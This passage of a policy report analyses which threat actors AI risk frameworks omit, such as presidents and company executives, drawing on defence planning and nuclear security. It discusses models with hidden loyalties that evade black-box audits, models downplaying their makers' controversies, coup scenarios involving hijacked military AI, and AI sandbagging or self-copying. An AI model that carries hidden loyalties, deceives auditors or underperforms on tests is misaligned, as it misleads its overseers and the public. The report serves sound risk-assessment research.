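Sharing powerful abilities also conflicts with the usual work on terrorist threats, because each additional person with access to a model that can design weapons might leak or misuse it. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and limit weapons research to several government bodies. It strongly advises against leaving any such ability with a single actor. A company that thought only about terrorists could easily do so, because the smallest possible group looks safest.

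### Hidden loyalties since the Forethought report

Researchers have since treated hidden loyalties as a separate security problem. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes them from open loyalties, such as a published instruction to favour the developer. Critics, customers and regulators can respond to an open loyalty but not to one they don't know about, so the paper calls for technical ways to find hidden loyalties.

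The closest thing to a real case is ambiguous. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) report a milder pattern, in which some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. These findings show that a model can favour its maker without any public instruction to do so, but neither shows that an executive ordered anything, and neither behaviour comes close to a coup.

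In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician in certain situations, then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models almost never found it unless they already knew which politician to ask about. Checks of the training data did better, but outside auditors often lack access to that data, and a company's leaders decide whether they get it. The loyalty was narrow and the models were far weaker than the leading ones, so the experiment does not show that anyone could build a system that schemes for years on a leader's behalf.

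Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, come closer to a conventional threat assessment. They list four actors who might tamper with a model: foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI and terrorists. They consider states the most likely, and leave out criminals because tampering pays less than theft or ransomware. They count executives as insiders and say they need particular scrutiny, because senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. These cases show that executives can deceive regulators and investors for years, but none involved an attempt to take over a state.

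The US government is not on that list. It appears instead as a victim and as a protector whose intelligence agencies would test companies' defences. Banerjee and Aarne come closest to treating the home government as a source of harm when they warn that official checks for political bias could themselves become political. Their proposals would help against a foreign spy, but they might not help against an official who wanted a model to favour the governing party, because that official might be running the tests.

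Other writers worry about influence gained without a coup. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that offices in every branch of the US government may come to use the same few models. A developer could then gain power by slightly biasing a very large number of answers in its favour. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, notes that the UN's scientific panel on AI has also raised concern about concentrated power.

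### How much depends on very advanced AI

Forethought states that all three mechanisms require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. The most demanding requirement would be robot soldiers that can replace an army. Anyone who doubts that such robots will arrive soon has good reason to doubt the scenarios in which they surround a parliament.

The less spectacular routes can work with much less capable AI. Governments often have legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them watch more people or prosecute more of their opponents. The consultant who built Mali's phone-monitoring software needed only an ordinary Claude subscription. Hidden loyalties fall in between. Crude ones are already possible, but a loyalty that good audits would miss, and that the AI could make its own plans to serve, probably requires better AI.

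Exclusive access depends mainly on how far AI takes over AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold for faster research makes this part of the argument more pressing than it was in 2025. But a company can speed up its research without gaining the decisive lead over its rivals that the coup scenarios usually require.

An assessor can therefore judge the study's scenarios separately. Surveillance and selective prosecution by governments deserve attention now, and unrestricted access inside companies deserves controls as research becomes more automated. Assessors can set aside the robot army scenario until there is evidence about robots.

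### Courts, armies and rival companies

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

Armies are the hardest obstacle for a company executive trying to seize power. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. As long as people hold most of the weapons, an executive with a very capable AI still has to overcome them. A government can also send police into a data centre or cut off its electricity. Forethought replies that an executive could secretly build a robot force in automated factories, but this is the least convincing part of its case because factories need land, power and suppliers, which are hard to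 hide.

Its better reply is that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when nobody else intervened, and that whether others intervene depends on what they expect to happen. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which requires no robots, a group of officers breaks into the AI system that most of the military relies on for advice and uses it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support.

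A head of state faces fewer obstacles than a company executive, because the army and the civil service already take orders from the head of state. Courts can rule against a president, but they depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and a ruling may change little, as with the dismissed inspectors general. If a leader removes checks one at a time, soldiers and judges may also never have a clear moment to refuse. Heads of state therefore seem the more plausible threat in the near future, even though much of the technical work focuses on company executives.

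Rival companies help protect the public if they are close behind the leader. Their models could check a competitor's systems for hidden loyalties, and they make it harder for anyone to be the only one with powerful abilities. Forethought agrees that a single project with a long lead is much more dangerous than several similar ones. But competitors protect the public only if they have access to each other's systems or customers use more than one supplier. Rival companies would also do little against a government with authority over all of them.

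The number of obstacles matters as well as their strength. If a plan had five independent steps and each had an even chance of working, the plan would succeed about 3% of the time. Forethought's point about interactions applies here, because an AI that gets a leader past the first obstacle may also help with the second, so the true figure could be well above 3%. It could also be far below 3% if one step is close to impossible.

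### A threshold without a past case

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. No coup has yet depended on AI, and most past coups took place in countries with weaker institutions than those where the leading AI companies are based. Historians can use these cases to explain how leaders take power, but not to estimate how much AI would help them.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that waiting for the first case would be a mistake. It describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and proposes that analysts generate and refine catastrophic scenarios before trying to quantify them.

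People can invent scenarios without limit. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists six broad dangers, from slow adoption of AI to "global tyranny" under a single unconstrained actor, and a company could not set a threshold for every scenario that fits under them. A scenario can reveal a gap in safeguards, such as a chief executive's unlogged access to an unrestricted model, but not how likely someone is to exploit it. A vivid example like Nathan Reeves may make the danger seem more likely than it is.

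The break-even analysis that DHS describes can show how likely a coup would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose a coup would cause $100 billion in harm, the lowest financial loss that counted as a catastrophe in the MIT survey. Keeping logs and requiring two people to approve access to unrestricted models might cost $10 million a year and halve the risk. These controls would be worth their cost if the chance of a coup were above 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. A measure that also halved the risk but cost $2 billion a year would be worth it only if the chance were above 4% a year. Both costs are invented, but the example shows why a scenario without past cases can justify modest controls and still be a poor reason to reorganise an industry.

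A threshold for those controls would also have to measure how a company uses and restricts its models, rather than what information the models can provide. Evaluators can test whether a model gives a novice dangerous help with biological weapons. To assess the risk of a seizure of power, they could track how much of a company's research AI does without human review, how many people can run its best model without safeguards, and whether any one of them can switch off the logs. A company can measure these things today without estimating how likely its chief executive is to attempt a coup.

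## How defence planners and nuclear regulators choose adversaries

Armed forces and nuclear power stations prepare for attacks that may never come, with limited money and little evidence about who would attack. Their planners have argued for decades about which adversaries to prepare for, how to describe them and who should deal with the rest.

### Planning for a named enemy

Threat-based planning starts with a particular enemy in a particular war. Planners specify the enemy's forces, the warning time and the order of events, then work out what they would need to win. In the 2002 RAND monograph *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis traces the American version to Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961. US planners chose one or two very demanding wars and assumed that forces fit for those could also handle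 lesser ones. Davis calls this a trick that worked because the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to fight it were useful almost anywhere.

After the Soviet collapse, planners planned instead for two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea. They assumed both enemies were stronger than seemed likely. Davis agreed that the United States needed large forces, but mainly for other reasons.

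A scenario can also be demanding in some ways and too easy in others. Davis found that the Pentagon's standard scenarios, despite its reputation for worst-case planning, tested some abilities hard but made very optimistic assumptions about others. For example, planners might assume an enormous invading army but give the defenders weeks of warning. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they assume that an attacker has a doctorate but gives up after five attempts.

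### Planning for what any enemy might do

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), largely finished before the September 11 attacks, announced a shift to capabilities-based planning, which concentrates on "how an adversary might fight" rather than on who the adversary is or where the war takes place. Officials reasoned that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the methods an enemy might use.

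Davis adds that planners must do this within a budget. Without that limit, the possibility of an unknown enemy could justify buying almost anything. His method starts with a long list of conflicts. His example has fifteen, ranging from a North Korean invasion to an attack on drug lords. Planners then vary the assumptions within each conflict, pick out the hardest tasks that recur, and compare ways of doing them.

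One such task is to stop an invading army within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days. Their surveillance, communications and strike forces must therefore be ready almost immediately, whoever the invader is.

Capabilities-based and "threat-based" planning overlap more than their names suggest. Davis considers the contrast misleading because all defence planners care about threats, and he objects instead to relying on one or two fixed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) reached a similar view. Critics still worry that capabilities-based planners will stop studying real opponents, and USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) calls the approach "intellectually lazy" for this reason. The criticism has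 some force, because a generic list of weapons doesn't show what a particular government fears or how its officers handle bad news. Davis accepts that serious planning needs specific scenarios, but he wants planners to use enough of them.

Listing more threats does not change much by itself. From about 1996 the Pentagon studied and war-gamed a wide range of dangers, but the big studies that influenced spending mostly kept to the old scenarios. Davis attributes this to organisational inertia. Naming an actor in an AI framework likewise changes little if the framework does not tie that actor to a test or safeguard.

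### Capability thresholds still assume an actor

The capability thresholds in AI frameworks resemble capabilities-based planning. A model crosses a threshold when it can do something dangerous, so the company does not have to predict which cult or gang will try to use it. Safeguards adopted with one kind of attacker in mind may also stop others.

But assumptions about actors return in two ways. Evaluators have to choose between novices and experts before they can measure uplift. Drafters also have certain actors in mind when they choose which abilities to cover. Thresholds for biological knowledge and hacking cover abilities that weak outsiders lack, and none of the three frameworks compared in detail earlier has a threshold for the routine police and office work that a ruler might want from a model.

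Davis sorts the assumptions in a war scenario into six categories. An AI assessor could use the same categories to vary the actor while keeping the model's abilities fixed. The last column illustrates how that might work.

| Category | In a war | In the misuse of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military context | Alliances and warning time | Who has authority over the model, and who would notice misuse |
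| Objectives and strategies | Conquest, or keeping US forces out of a region | Mass killing, money, espionage or political power |
| Forces | Size and type of the armies | People, money and computing power |
| Effectiveness of the forces | Training, morale and cohesion | Skill with AI, patience and willingness to obey |
| Environment | Terrain and weather | Customer account, stolen copy or internal access |
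| Other assumptions | Speed of advance | Number of attempts and failure rate of safeguards |

An assessor who worked through the table for a model with strong hacking abilities would soon reach the case of an executive with internal access and political aims. The assessor would not learn how likely that case is, but would have to give a reason for leaving it out.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. This was reasonable at the time because Germany had lost, Russia was in civil war and Britain was deep in debt.

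The British government had been planning on the assumption that it would not fight a major war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the cabinet to restart the ten years automatically each day, which meant that war was always assumed to be at least ten years away. The rule stayed in force unless the government decided otherwise, so anyone who thought the danger had grown had to persuade the cabinet to abandon it.

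Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 and fought Chinese forces in Shanghai in early 1932. That March, the British cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule, under which the services had planned on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. But it warned them that this did not justify higher spending without regard to the economic crisis. Large-scale rearmament began only several years later.

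Historians disagree about how much harm Britain's Ten Year Rule did. The head of the navy complained in 1931 that the rule and the need for economy had left the fleet unable to protect British trade. Older accounts, including Stephen Roskill's naval history, say the rule gave the Treasury a powerful way to hold down defence spending. John Ferris argued in 1987 that it did little to control the services' policies in its first five years. Annual defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but most of that drop came in the first two years, when Britain was demobilising anyway. Churchill pointed out in his memoirs that he left office in 1929 and war did not come until the autumn of 1939.

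The case against the rule is strongest for the years after 1928, though even then its effects are hard to separate from those of the Depression and widespread hopes for disarmament. The rule's clearest fault was that nobody had to defend the assumption again as conditions changed. Anthropic did better with its April 2026 exclusion of sabotage against governments and rival developers, which it tied to the small number of customers and dropped by August. An AI company could similarly state when each exclusion ends, such as at a certain number of customers or level of ability.

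### Planning against one main rival

American planning has since partly returned to named enemies. The 2018 defence strategy put competition with China and Russia first, and the 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge". The January 2026 strategy puts defending the homeland first and deterring China second.

Concentrating on China makes plans easier to test. Analysts who study an attack on Taiwan can count ships, measure distances and work out which supplies would run out. War games at the think tank CSIS suggested that the United States would run out of some long-range precision missiles in less than a week. Planners would probably have missed this shortage if they had only promised, in general terms, to be ready for any enemy.

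Planning around one main adversary leaves less attention for opponents who fight differently. From late 2023, the US Navy fired expensive interceptor missiles at cheap drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Ships designed for a stronger enemy could do this, but the expense would be hard to sustain. In AI risk assessment, the novice who wants a biological weapon has a role like China's in US defence planning. Researchers have produced careful trials by concentrating on that novice, but they can say much less about a state-funded scientist or a company executive.

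### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. One describes saboteurs who want to release radiation, and the other describes thieves who want material for a nuclear weapon. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section, as it stood in July 2026, gives both groups almost the same characteristics:

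- military training, enough knowledge to find the right equipment, and willingness to kill or die
- the ability to attack as one group or several, through different entrances
- silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents
- land vehicles and boats, including vehicle bombs on land and water
- help from a knowledgeable insider, who may only pass on information or may join the violence
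- an internal threat
- a cyberattack

The description covers the attackers' skills and equipment but not their nationality or cause, so it works much like capabilities-based planning. It is far more specific than most AI frameworks. A separate, restricted version gives details such as the number of attackers and the size of their bombs. Plants must defend against these attackers with "high assurance", according to the Federal Register (2007).

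*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC arrives at those details. NRC staff first exclude equipment that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. They then consider who has used the remaining weapons, how often, in what kind of country and against what kind of target. When the NRC revised the description after September 11, it set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. Staff considered a larger number but thought a bigger group would be more likely to attract attention before it could strike.

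Inspectors test the defences with mock attacks, which the NRC planned to hold at each site every three years. The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the description. GAO warned that a plant's ability to stop a real attack therefore depends on how closely the attack matches the description.

Changes to the description have tended to follow events. The NRC added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant. It next revised the description in 2003. Attacks from the air remain outside the description, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported when the NRC updated it. The danger was not new. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* recounts how three hijackers threatened in November 1972 to crash an airliner into the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.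 The NRC has dealt with aircraft through other rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), a 2009 rule required reactors to adopt procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats.

Some of these requirements may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to rewrite many of its reactor rules, including those for existing plants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026 alone (*NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

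### Turkey Point and the exclusion of enemies

US nuclear rules also explicitly exclude some attackers. Section 50.13, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), does not require a reactor's owner to design it to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Another NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts*, repeats the exclusion for other kinds of licence.

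The rule dates from a dispute over two reactors that a power company applied in 1966 to build at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami (*Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 1968). Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, should consider the danger over the reactors' whole expected life, from 1970 to 2011, not just the world situation in 1967.

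The commission refused to hear evidence on the question and wrote its refusal into a general rule while the case was under way. It described the rule as its established practice, though NRC officials later told GAO that the provision was meant for a possible Cuban attack. The commission gave three reasons. A civilian company could not predict an enemy's weapons or design a reactor to withstand them all. The armed forces had long defended the country against foreign enemies, and all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and public hearings were a poor place to discuss the rest.

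The court ruled for the commission. It found no sign that Congress had wanted reactor owners to prove their plants safe from a foreign military. It read the commission's decision as a judgment that such a requirement would stifle civilian nuclear power, and said Congress had given the commission the authority to make that judgment. The court decided who had to prepare for a Cuban attack without finding that one was unlikely.

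The court said Congress did expect an applicant to prove that a plant was secure against the applicant's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity". On that reasoning, an operator can leave defence against a foreign air force to the state but has to show that the plant is secure against the operator itself. AI frameworks that cover outside attackers but omit the company's leaders come close to reversing this division.

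The less famous second half of Section 50.13 also exempts reactor owners from protecting their plants against the effects of weapons that the United States uses or deploys in its own defence activities. The rule therefore mentions the home government as a possible source of damage, though not a hostile one, but excludes it.

### Industry's influence on the threat description

The word "enemy" mattered again after September 11. In January 2003, NRC staff sent a draft of their new threat description to the nuclear industry, state governments and other agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several parts. The table summarises GAO's account of the dispute.

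| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the vehicle bomb | Such a bomb was unlikely, and some sites lacked land for barriers far enough away | Staff reduced it to the size that industry proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
| Certain weapons | Defending against one would cost $1 million to $7 million a site, plus up to $2 million a year | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
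| A violent insider | Defences would cost $2 million to $8 million a site, plus $5 million a year for staff | Staff kept it, but the commissioners let plants reduce its likelihood by screening employees |

The industry also argued that some of the weapons, and the larger bomb, were typical of an enemy of the United States, so section 50.13 made defending against them the government's responsibility. One commissioner used the same argument to exclude the two weapons that the staff had wanted to keep. Because the commission had no agreed definition of an enemy, a rule that once concerned Cuban bombers could also excuse plants from preparing for weapons that terrorists might carry.

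NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, rather than from industry pressure. They had consulted industry during the threat analysis to save time after September 11, and said they had since gone back to consulting it afterwards, as they normally did. They also thought that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and that the voting records explained the decisions well enough.

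GAO called the overall process generally logical and well defined. It found that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence, but did not conclude that industry had dictated the result. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO was more severe, telling Congress that the review described "inappropriate influence" by the industry (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

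The evidence gives reason to suspect that industry influenced the NRC's choice of adversary, but does not prove it. NRC staff adopted industry's figure for the size of the bomb and, according to GAO, made changes that industry had recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. But they also kept the violent insider and one of the disputed weapons despite industry's objections. The Department of Energy, which guards its own nuclear sites, relied on similar intelligence about the number of attackers but included weapons that the NRC left out. This suggests that the choice of adversary depended partly on judgements about what private companies should have to stop.

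The commissioners can properly consider cost, and GAO accepted that they could decide what was reasonable for a private security force. But if they make that decision while describing the threat, a reader cannot tell whether they left out a weapon because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because plants cannot afford to defend against it. GAO therefore recommended that a separate office handle industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what to exclude. The NRC later arranged for another branch to evaluate such comments first.

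Anthropic's security appendix is clearer than the NRC was about why some attackers are excluded. Readers can see that feasibility is at least part of the reason it excludes the most advanced state attackers.

### How nuclear security treats insiders

Nuclear rules cover insiders both as helpers of outside attackers and as a threat on their own. An older version of the regulation, reproduced on the legal website Chan Robles, included "an employee (in any position)", which on its face extends to the most senior manager. A Congressional Research Service list of proposed changes (2006) included a more flexible definition, and the current text simply refers to an internal threat.

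The main defence is to screen and monitor employees. To rely on the provision that the commissioners added in 2003, a plant had to carry out background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations, and supervisors had to review their staff every year. The commissioners believed, as the NRC long had, that these measures made a violent insider less likely. Industry had estimated that the extra staff needed to stop such an insider would cost $5 million per site each year, or about $325 million across the country's 65 sites. Screening was presumably cheaper, but it does not stop somebody who passes every check and then changes sides.

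A yearly review by a supervisor also works poorly for a chief executive. Other nuclear rules put some limits on managers. Reactor operators need individual federal licences to work and risk losing them if they follow an improper order, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. Engineers at AI companies have no comparable licence, and no government inspectors are stationed where they work. An AI company could set up weaker versions of these checks by giving several people the power to refuse access to an unrestricted model and protecting them from dismissal for refusing.

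### Who is responsible for the missing actors

Leaving an adversary out of the operator's duties is easier to justify if someone else has accepted responsibility for defending against it. The Atomic Energy Commission could point to the armed forces, which had weapons and were already responsible for defending Florida. The next table applies this test to actors that AI assessments often leave out.

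| Actor | Who might be responsible | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states that steal weights | Intelligence and security agencies | They can warn and investigate, but do not guard developers' servers as an army guards a border |
| Sophisticated insiders | The developer, police and prosecutors | Prosecutors usually act after the theft |
| Rival companies that copy models | The developer and the courts | Judgments are hard to enforce abroad |
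| Company leaders | The board | None of the laws examined earlier requires it to assess a seizure of power by executives |
| Home government | Courts, legislatures and inspectors general | They often lack access to the AI systems and the staff to examine them |
| Misaligned AI | Developers and government institutes | Public emergency plans may have no scenario for it |

Excluding foreign states comes closest to the nuclear model, since governments already run counter-intelligence services. But a developer that excludes a powerful foreign state from its risk assessment still has the weights on its own computers, and no agency has promised to stop that state from stealing them. The exclusion therefore reduces the developer's obligations without adding to anyone else's.

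Company leaders are the clearest omission. A board can dismiss a chief executive but may never receive an assessment of what that person could do with the company's models. The nuclear exclusion would not justify this omission even as a precedent, because the court in *Siegel* left licence holders responsible for their own treachery.

Handing over responsibility can also leave gaps in defence. A nuclear plant prepares for attackers up to a certain strength, and the government is supposed to deal with anything stronger. After September 11 the Department of Homeland Security began reviewing security beyond the plants' fences, and by December 2005 it had finished 14 sites. Until it had reviewed the rest, nobody could be confident that the government could handle the attackers that plants weren't prepared for.

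### Why defence planners leave out their own government

All fifteen conflicts on Davis's list take place abroad or involve foreign opponents, and none has an American official as the enemy. This is partly because the people who would have to name such an enemy are government employees. According to Davis, the defence secretary sets the requirements within the president's guidance.

Defence planners also leave out their own government on principle. In a democracy the armed forces obey elected leaders, and officers who planned to defeat those leaders would be preparing a coup. Constitutions therefore rely on other institutions to restrain the government. In the United States, Congress controls military spending and cannot fund the army for more than two years at a time. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of troops as police. Officers swear to support the Constitution rather than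 the president, and they have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

These checks can be slow. President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025. A federal judge ruled in September that their use had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, and an appeals court put the ruling on hold within days.

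Safeguards against rogue insiders can also leave out the most senior person. The US military requires at least two people to act together to launch a nuclear weapon, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Even in this system, one of the strictest in the world, the main checks on the president are elections, impeachment and the consciences of subordinates.

The constitutional reason for silence applies much less to AI companies, which can study how their own government might misuse a model without disobeying a chain of command. It applies more strongly to government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, though a legislature could commission the work from someone independent.

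AI could also weaken the checks that defence planners rely on when they leave the home government out of their plans. If obedient AI systems replaced many officers, as in Forethought's first mechanism, that omission would rest on an assumption that was no longer true. The Ten Year Rule also rested on an outdated assumption by the time the cabinet dropped it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

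A nuclear plant's attackers mostly have to break in, whereas most people who misuse an AI model are customers with ordinary access to it. The closest parallel is between the theft of nuclear material and the theft of model weights. Even there, a plant can detect a theft by weighing its uranium, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place.

The regulation does not include an adversary like a misaligned AI because, although a reactor can fail, it cannot detect an inspection and change its behaviour until the inspectors leave. Nuclear security offers no guidance on protecting a system that might itself be an attacker.

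The state also has different interests in a nuclear plant and an AI model. The US government has no obvious reason to want a meltdown in Florida, so it is a natural protector of the plant. But it could have many uses for a powerful AI model, some of them harmful to its own citizens. A developer that relies on the intelligence services to stop foreign spies is relying on agencies that might want the model themselves. That may still be the best arrangement against foreign theft, but it cannot also protect against the home government.

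Nuclear plants have a regulator that decides which attackers they must defeat. GAO was concerned that companies had commented on a draft of that decision. Most AI developers write the whole description of their attackers themselves, under commercial pressure, and can revise it whenever they like.

The nuclear system is too slow to copy directly. By 2006 the NRC had revised its threat description twice in more than 25 years. That pace may suit reactors that run for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months, and each new model may help attackers the previous one could not.

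## Reasons for leaving actors out

AI developers write their own descriptions of attackers and have reasons for choosing whom to include. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have all published tests for deciding which risks deserve the closest attention. These tests apply to risks rather than people, so someone leaves out a president or a chief executive only after deciding that the harm that person might do fails a test.

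### Published tests for choosing risks

OpenAI reserves its strictest treatment for "Tracked Categories", abilities that it measures before each major release. An ability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm
- measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
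- net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that threat actor using the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right

This wording is from April 2025 and may change, since OpenAI has said it is rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023.

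The Frontier Model Forum has similar criteria: AI must add to the risk, the harm must be severe and large in scale, the path to it must be credible, and the effects must be sudden or potentially irreversible. It does not require the risk to be measurable, but it warns developers against becoming "overly speculative". It also notes that governments generally acknowledge the risks in company frameworks, while views of other AI risks may depend on culture.

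Anthropic gives its criteria for choosing threats in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report. It looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It gives higher priority to threats that are unlikely to come with early warning, or where its work would also help with other threats. Anthropic keeps the list short because it expects to build better safeguards that way than by dividing its staff among more threats.

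### A president and a chief executive

The table applies these criteria to two cases that company assessments leave out.

| Criterion | A president who uses AI to find and jail critics | A chief executive who uses the company's models to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Credible path to harm | Yes, with similar cases on record | Detailed scenarios but no past case |
| Measurable with capability tests | Poorly, because much of the work is ordinary | Partly, through tests of automated research |
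| Severe | Only if thousands die or suffer grave injury | Probably, though a bloodless coup might not count |
| AI adds something new | In cost and scale more than in kind | Yes, by replacing staff who could refuse |
| Sudden or irreversible | Gradual, but perhaps irreversible | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Consistent with history | Yes | No, unless AI changes the pattern |

OpenAI's definition of severity is the main reason for excluding the president. A government that jailed a few hundred journalists and never held another free election might kill nobody. The president's actions also may not count as "net new", since police states existed long before 2021. But OpenAI's wording includes the cost and scale of the outcome, and AI could change both. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for roughly 16 million people, and a ruler with capable AI might need far fewer.

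Anthropic's historical check is a reason to include the president. Governments killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, while the anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in the United States in recent decades, killed five people. Anthropic reasonably includes biological weapons anyway because it expects AI to change that record, but it could make the same allowance for other actors.

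By contrast, there is little precedent for a chief executive using a company to seize a state. The closest may be the East India Company's takeover of Bengal in the eighteenth century, and that company had a private army. Under Anthropic's criteria, the case for including chief executives therefore depends on whether there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Forethought's argument about loyal AI staff is one such reason, whether or not it is convincing.

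The need for a measurement does not by itself rule out the chief executive as a threat actor under OpenAI's criteria. Measurability looks like the main obstacle, since no test can show whether an executive wants power, but OpenAI already tests for the ability that such an executive would need. Its AI Self-improvement category reaches the Critical level when a model can fully automate AI research, or when it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI worries that progress at that speed would outrun its oversight and threaten human control of the AI. It does not discuss the case where one person keeps control and everyone else loses it, but the same test could serve both threat models.

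### Five possible explanations

The criteria leave room for judgement, so they can't fully explain the omissions. Each of the five explanations below predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the risk | Actors come in once a test exists, and the rest go on a list for further research |
| Somebody else has the duty | Documents name the actor and say who is responsible |
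| The law narrows the scope | Company lists match legal definitions and change when the law does |
| Naming the actor is costly | Authors omit those with power over them, and outsiders name them |
| The risk is small | Omitted actors worry experts little and seldom appear in incident records |

Difficulty of measurement explains some of the omissions. Researchers can run uplift trials with novices, who appear in every framework that describes an attacker for CBRN weapons, but they cannot run such trials on chief executives. In 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

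However, OpenAI moved those risks to its "Research Categories", which cover dangers that it cannot yet measure well or that do not meet its other criteria. The other four entries all concern what an AI system might do, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or copying itself, and none concerns company leaders or governments. Difficulty of measurement can explain why an actor has no threshold, but not why the actor is also missing from the list of things to study.

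**Someone else's responsibility.** OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a good example. When it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it said that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its usage rules and to state laws on labelling AI content. Fortune (2025) reports that some specialists praised the overall revision for its clearer risk categories, while others, including a former OpenAI employee, raised concerns about it. Readers could still see what OpenAI had moved and where.

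None of the frameworks compared earlier assigns anyone responsibility for dealing with a dangerous chief executive in this way. Nor does any of them include the argument that courts and legislatures should restrain the home government, though a company could reasonably make it.

**Law.** Legal definitions affect what companies write. OpenAI produced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European rules. The framework uses California's threshold for harm, which is far lower than the one OpenAI had set for itself, and adopts the four risks in the EU's code of practice. One of these, harmful manipulation, closely resembles the persuasion category OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

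In that case California's law widened the list. The law cannot have caused the original omissions, because Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, more than two years before the law took effect. The legal exemptions for governments may help explain why the gaps persist, since a company can leave them unfilled without breaking any rule.

Assessments may leave out some actors because naming them is politically risky. This reason best fits the omission of home governments. Washington and Beijing each describe the other as a danger, Britain defines state threats as foreign, and Anthropic's example of a state with a runaway lead in AI is an authoritarian regime. Forethought, which is neither a developer nor a regulator, does name presidents and AI executives. The Frontier Model Forum's remark about risks that governments generally acknowledge suggests one way this omission happens, since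 governments readily agree that terrorists should not have nerve gas but few will agree that they are a threat themselves.

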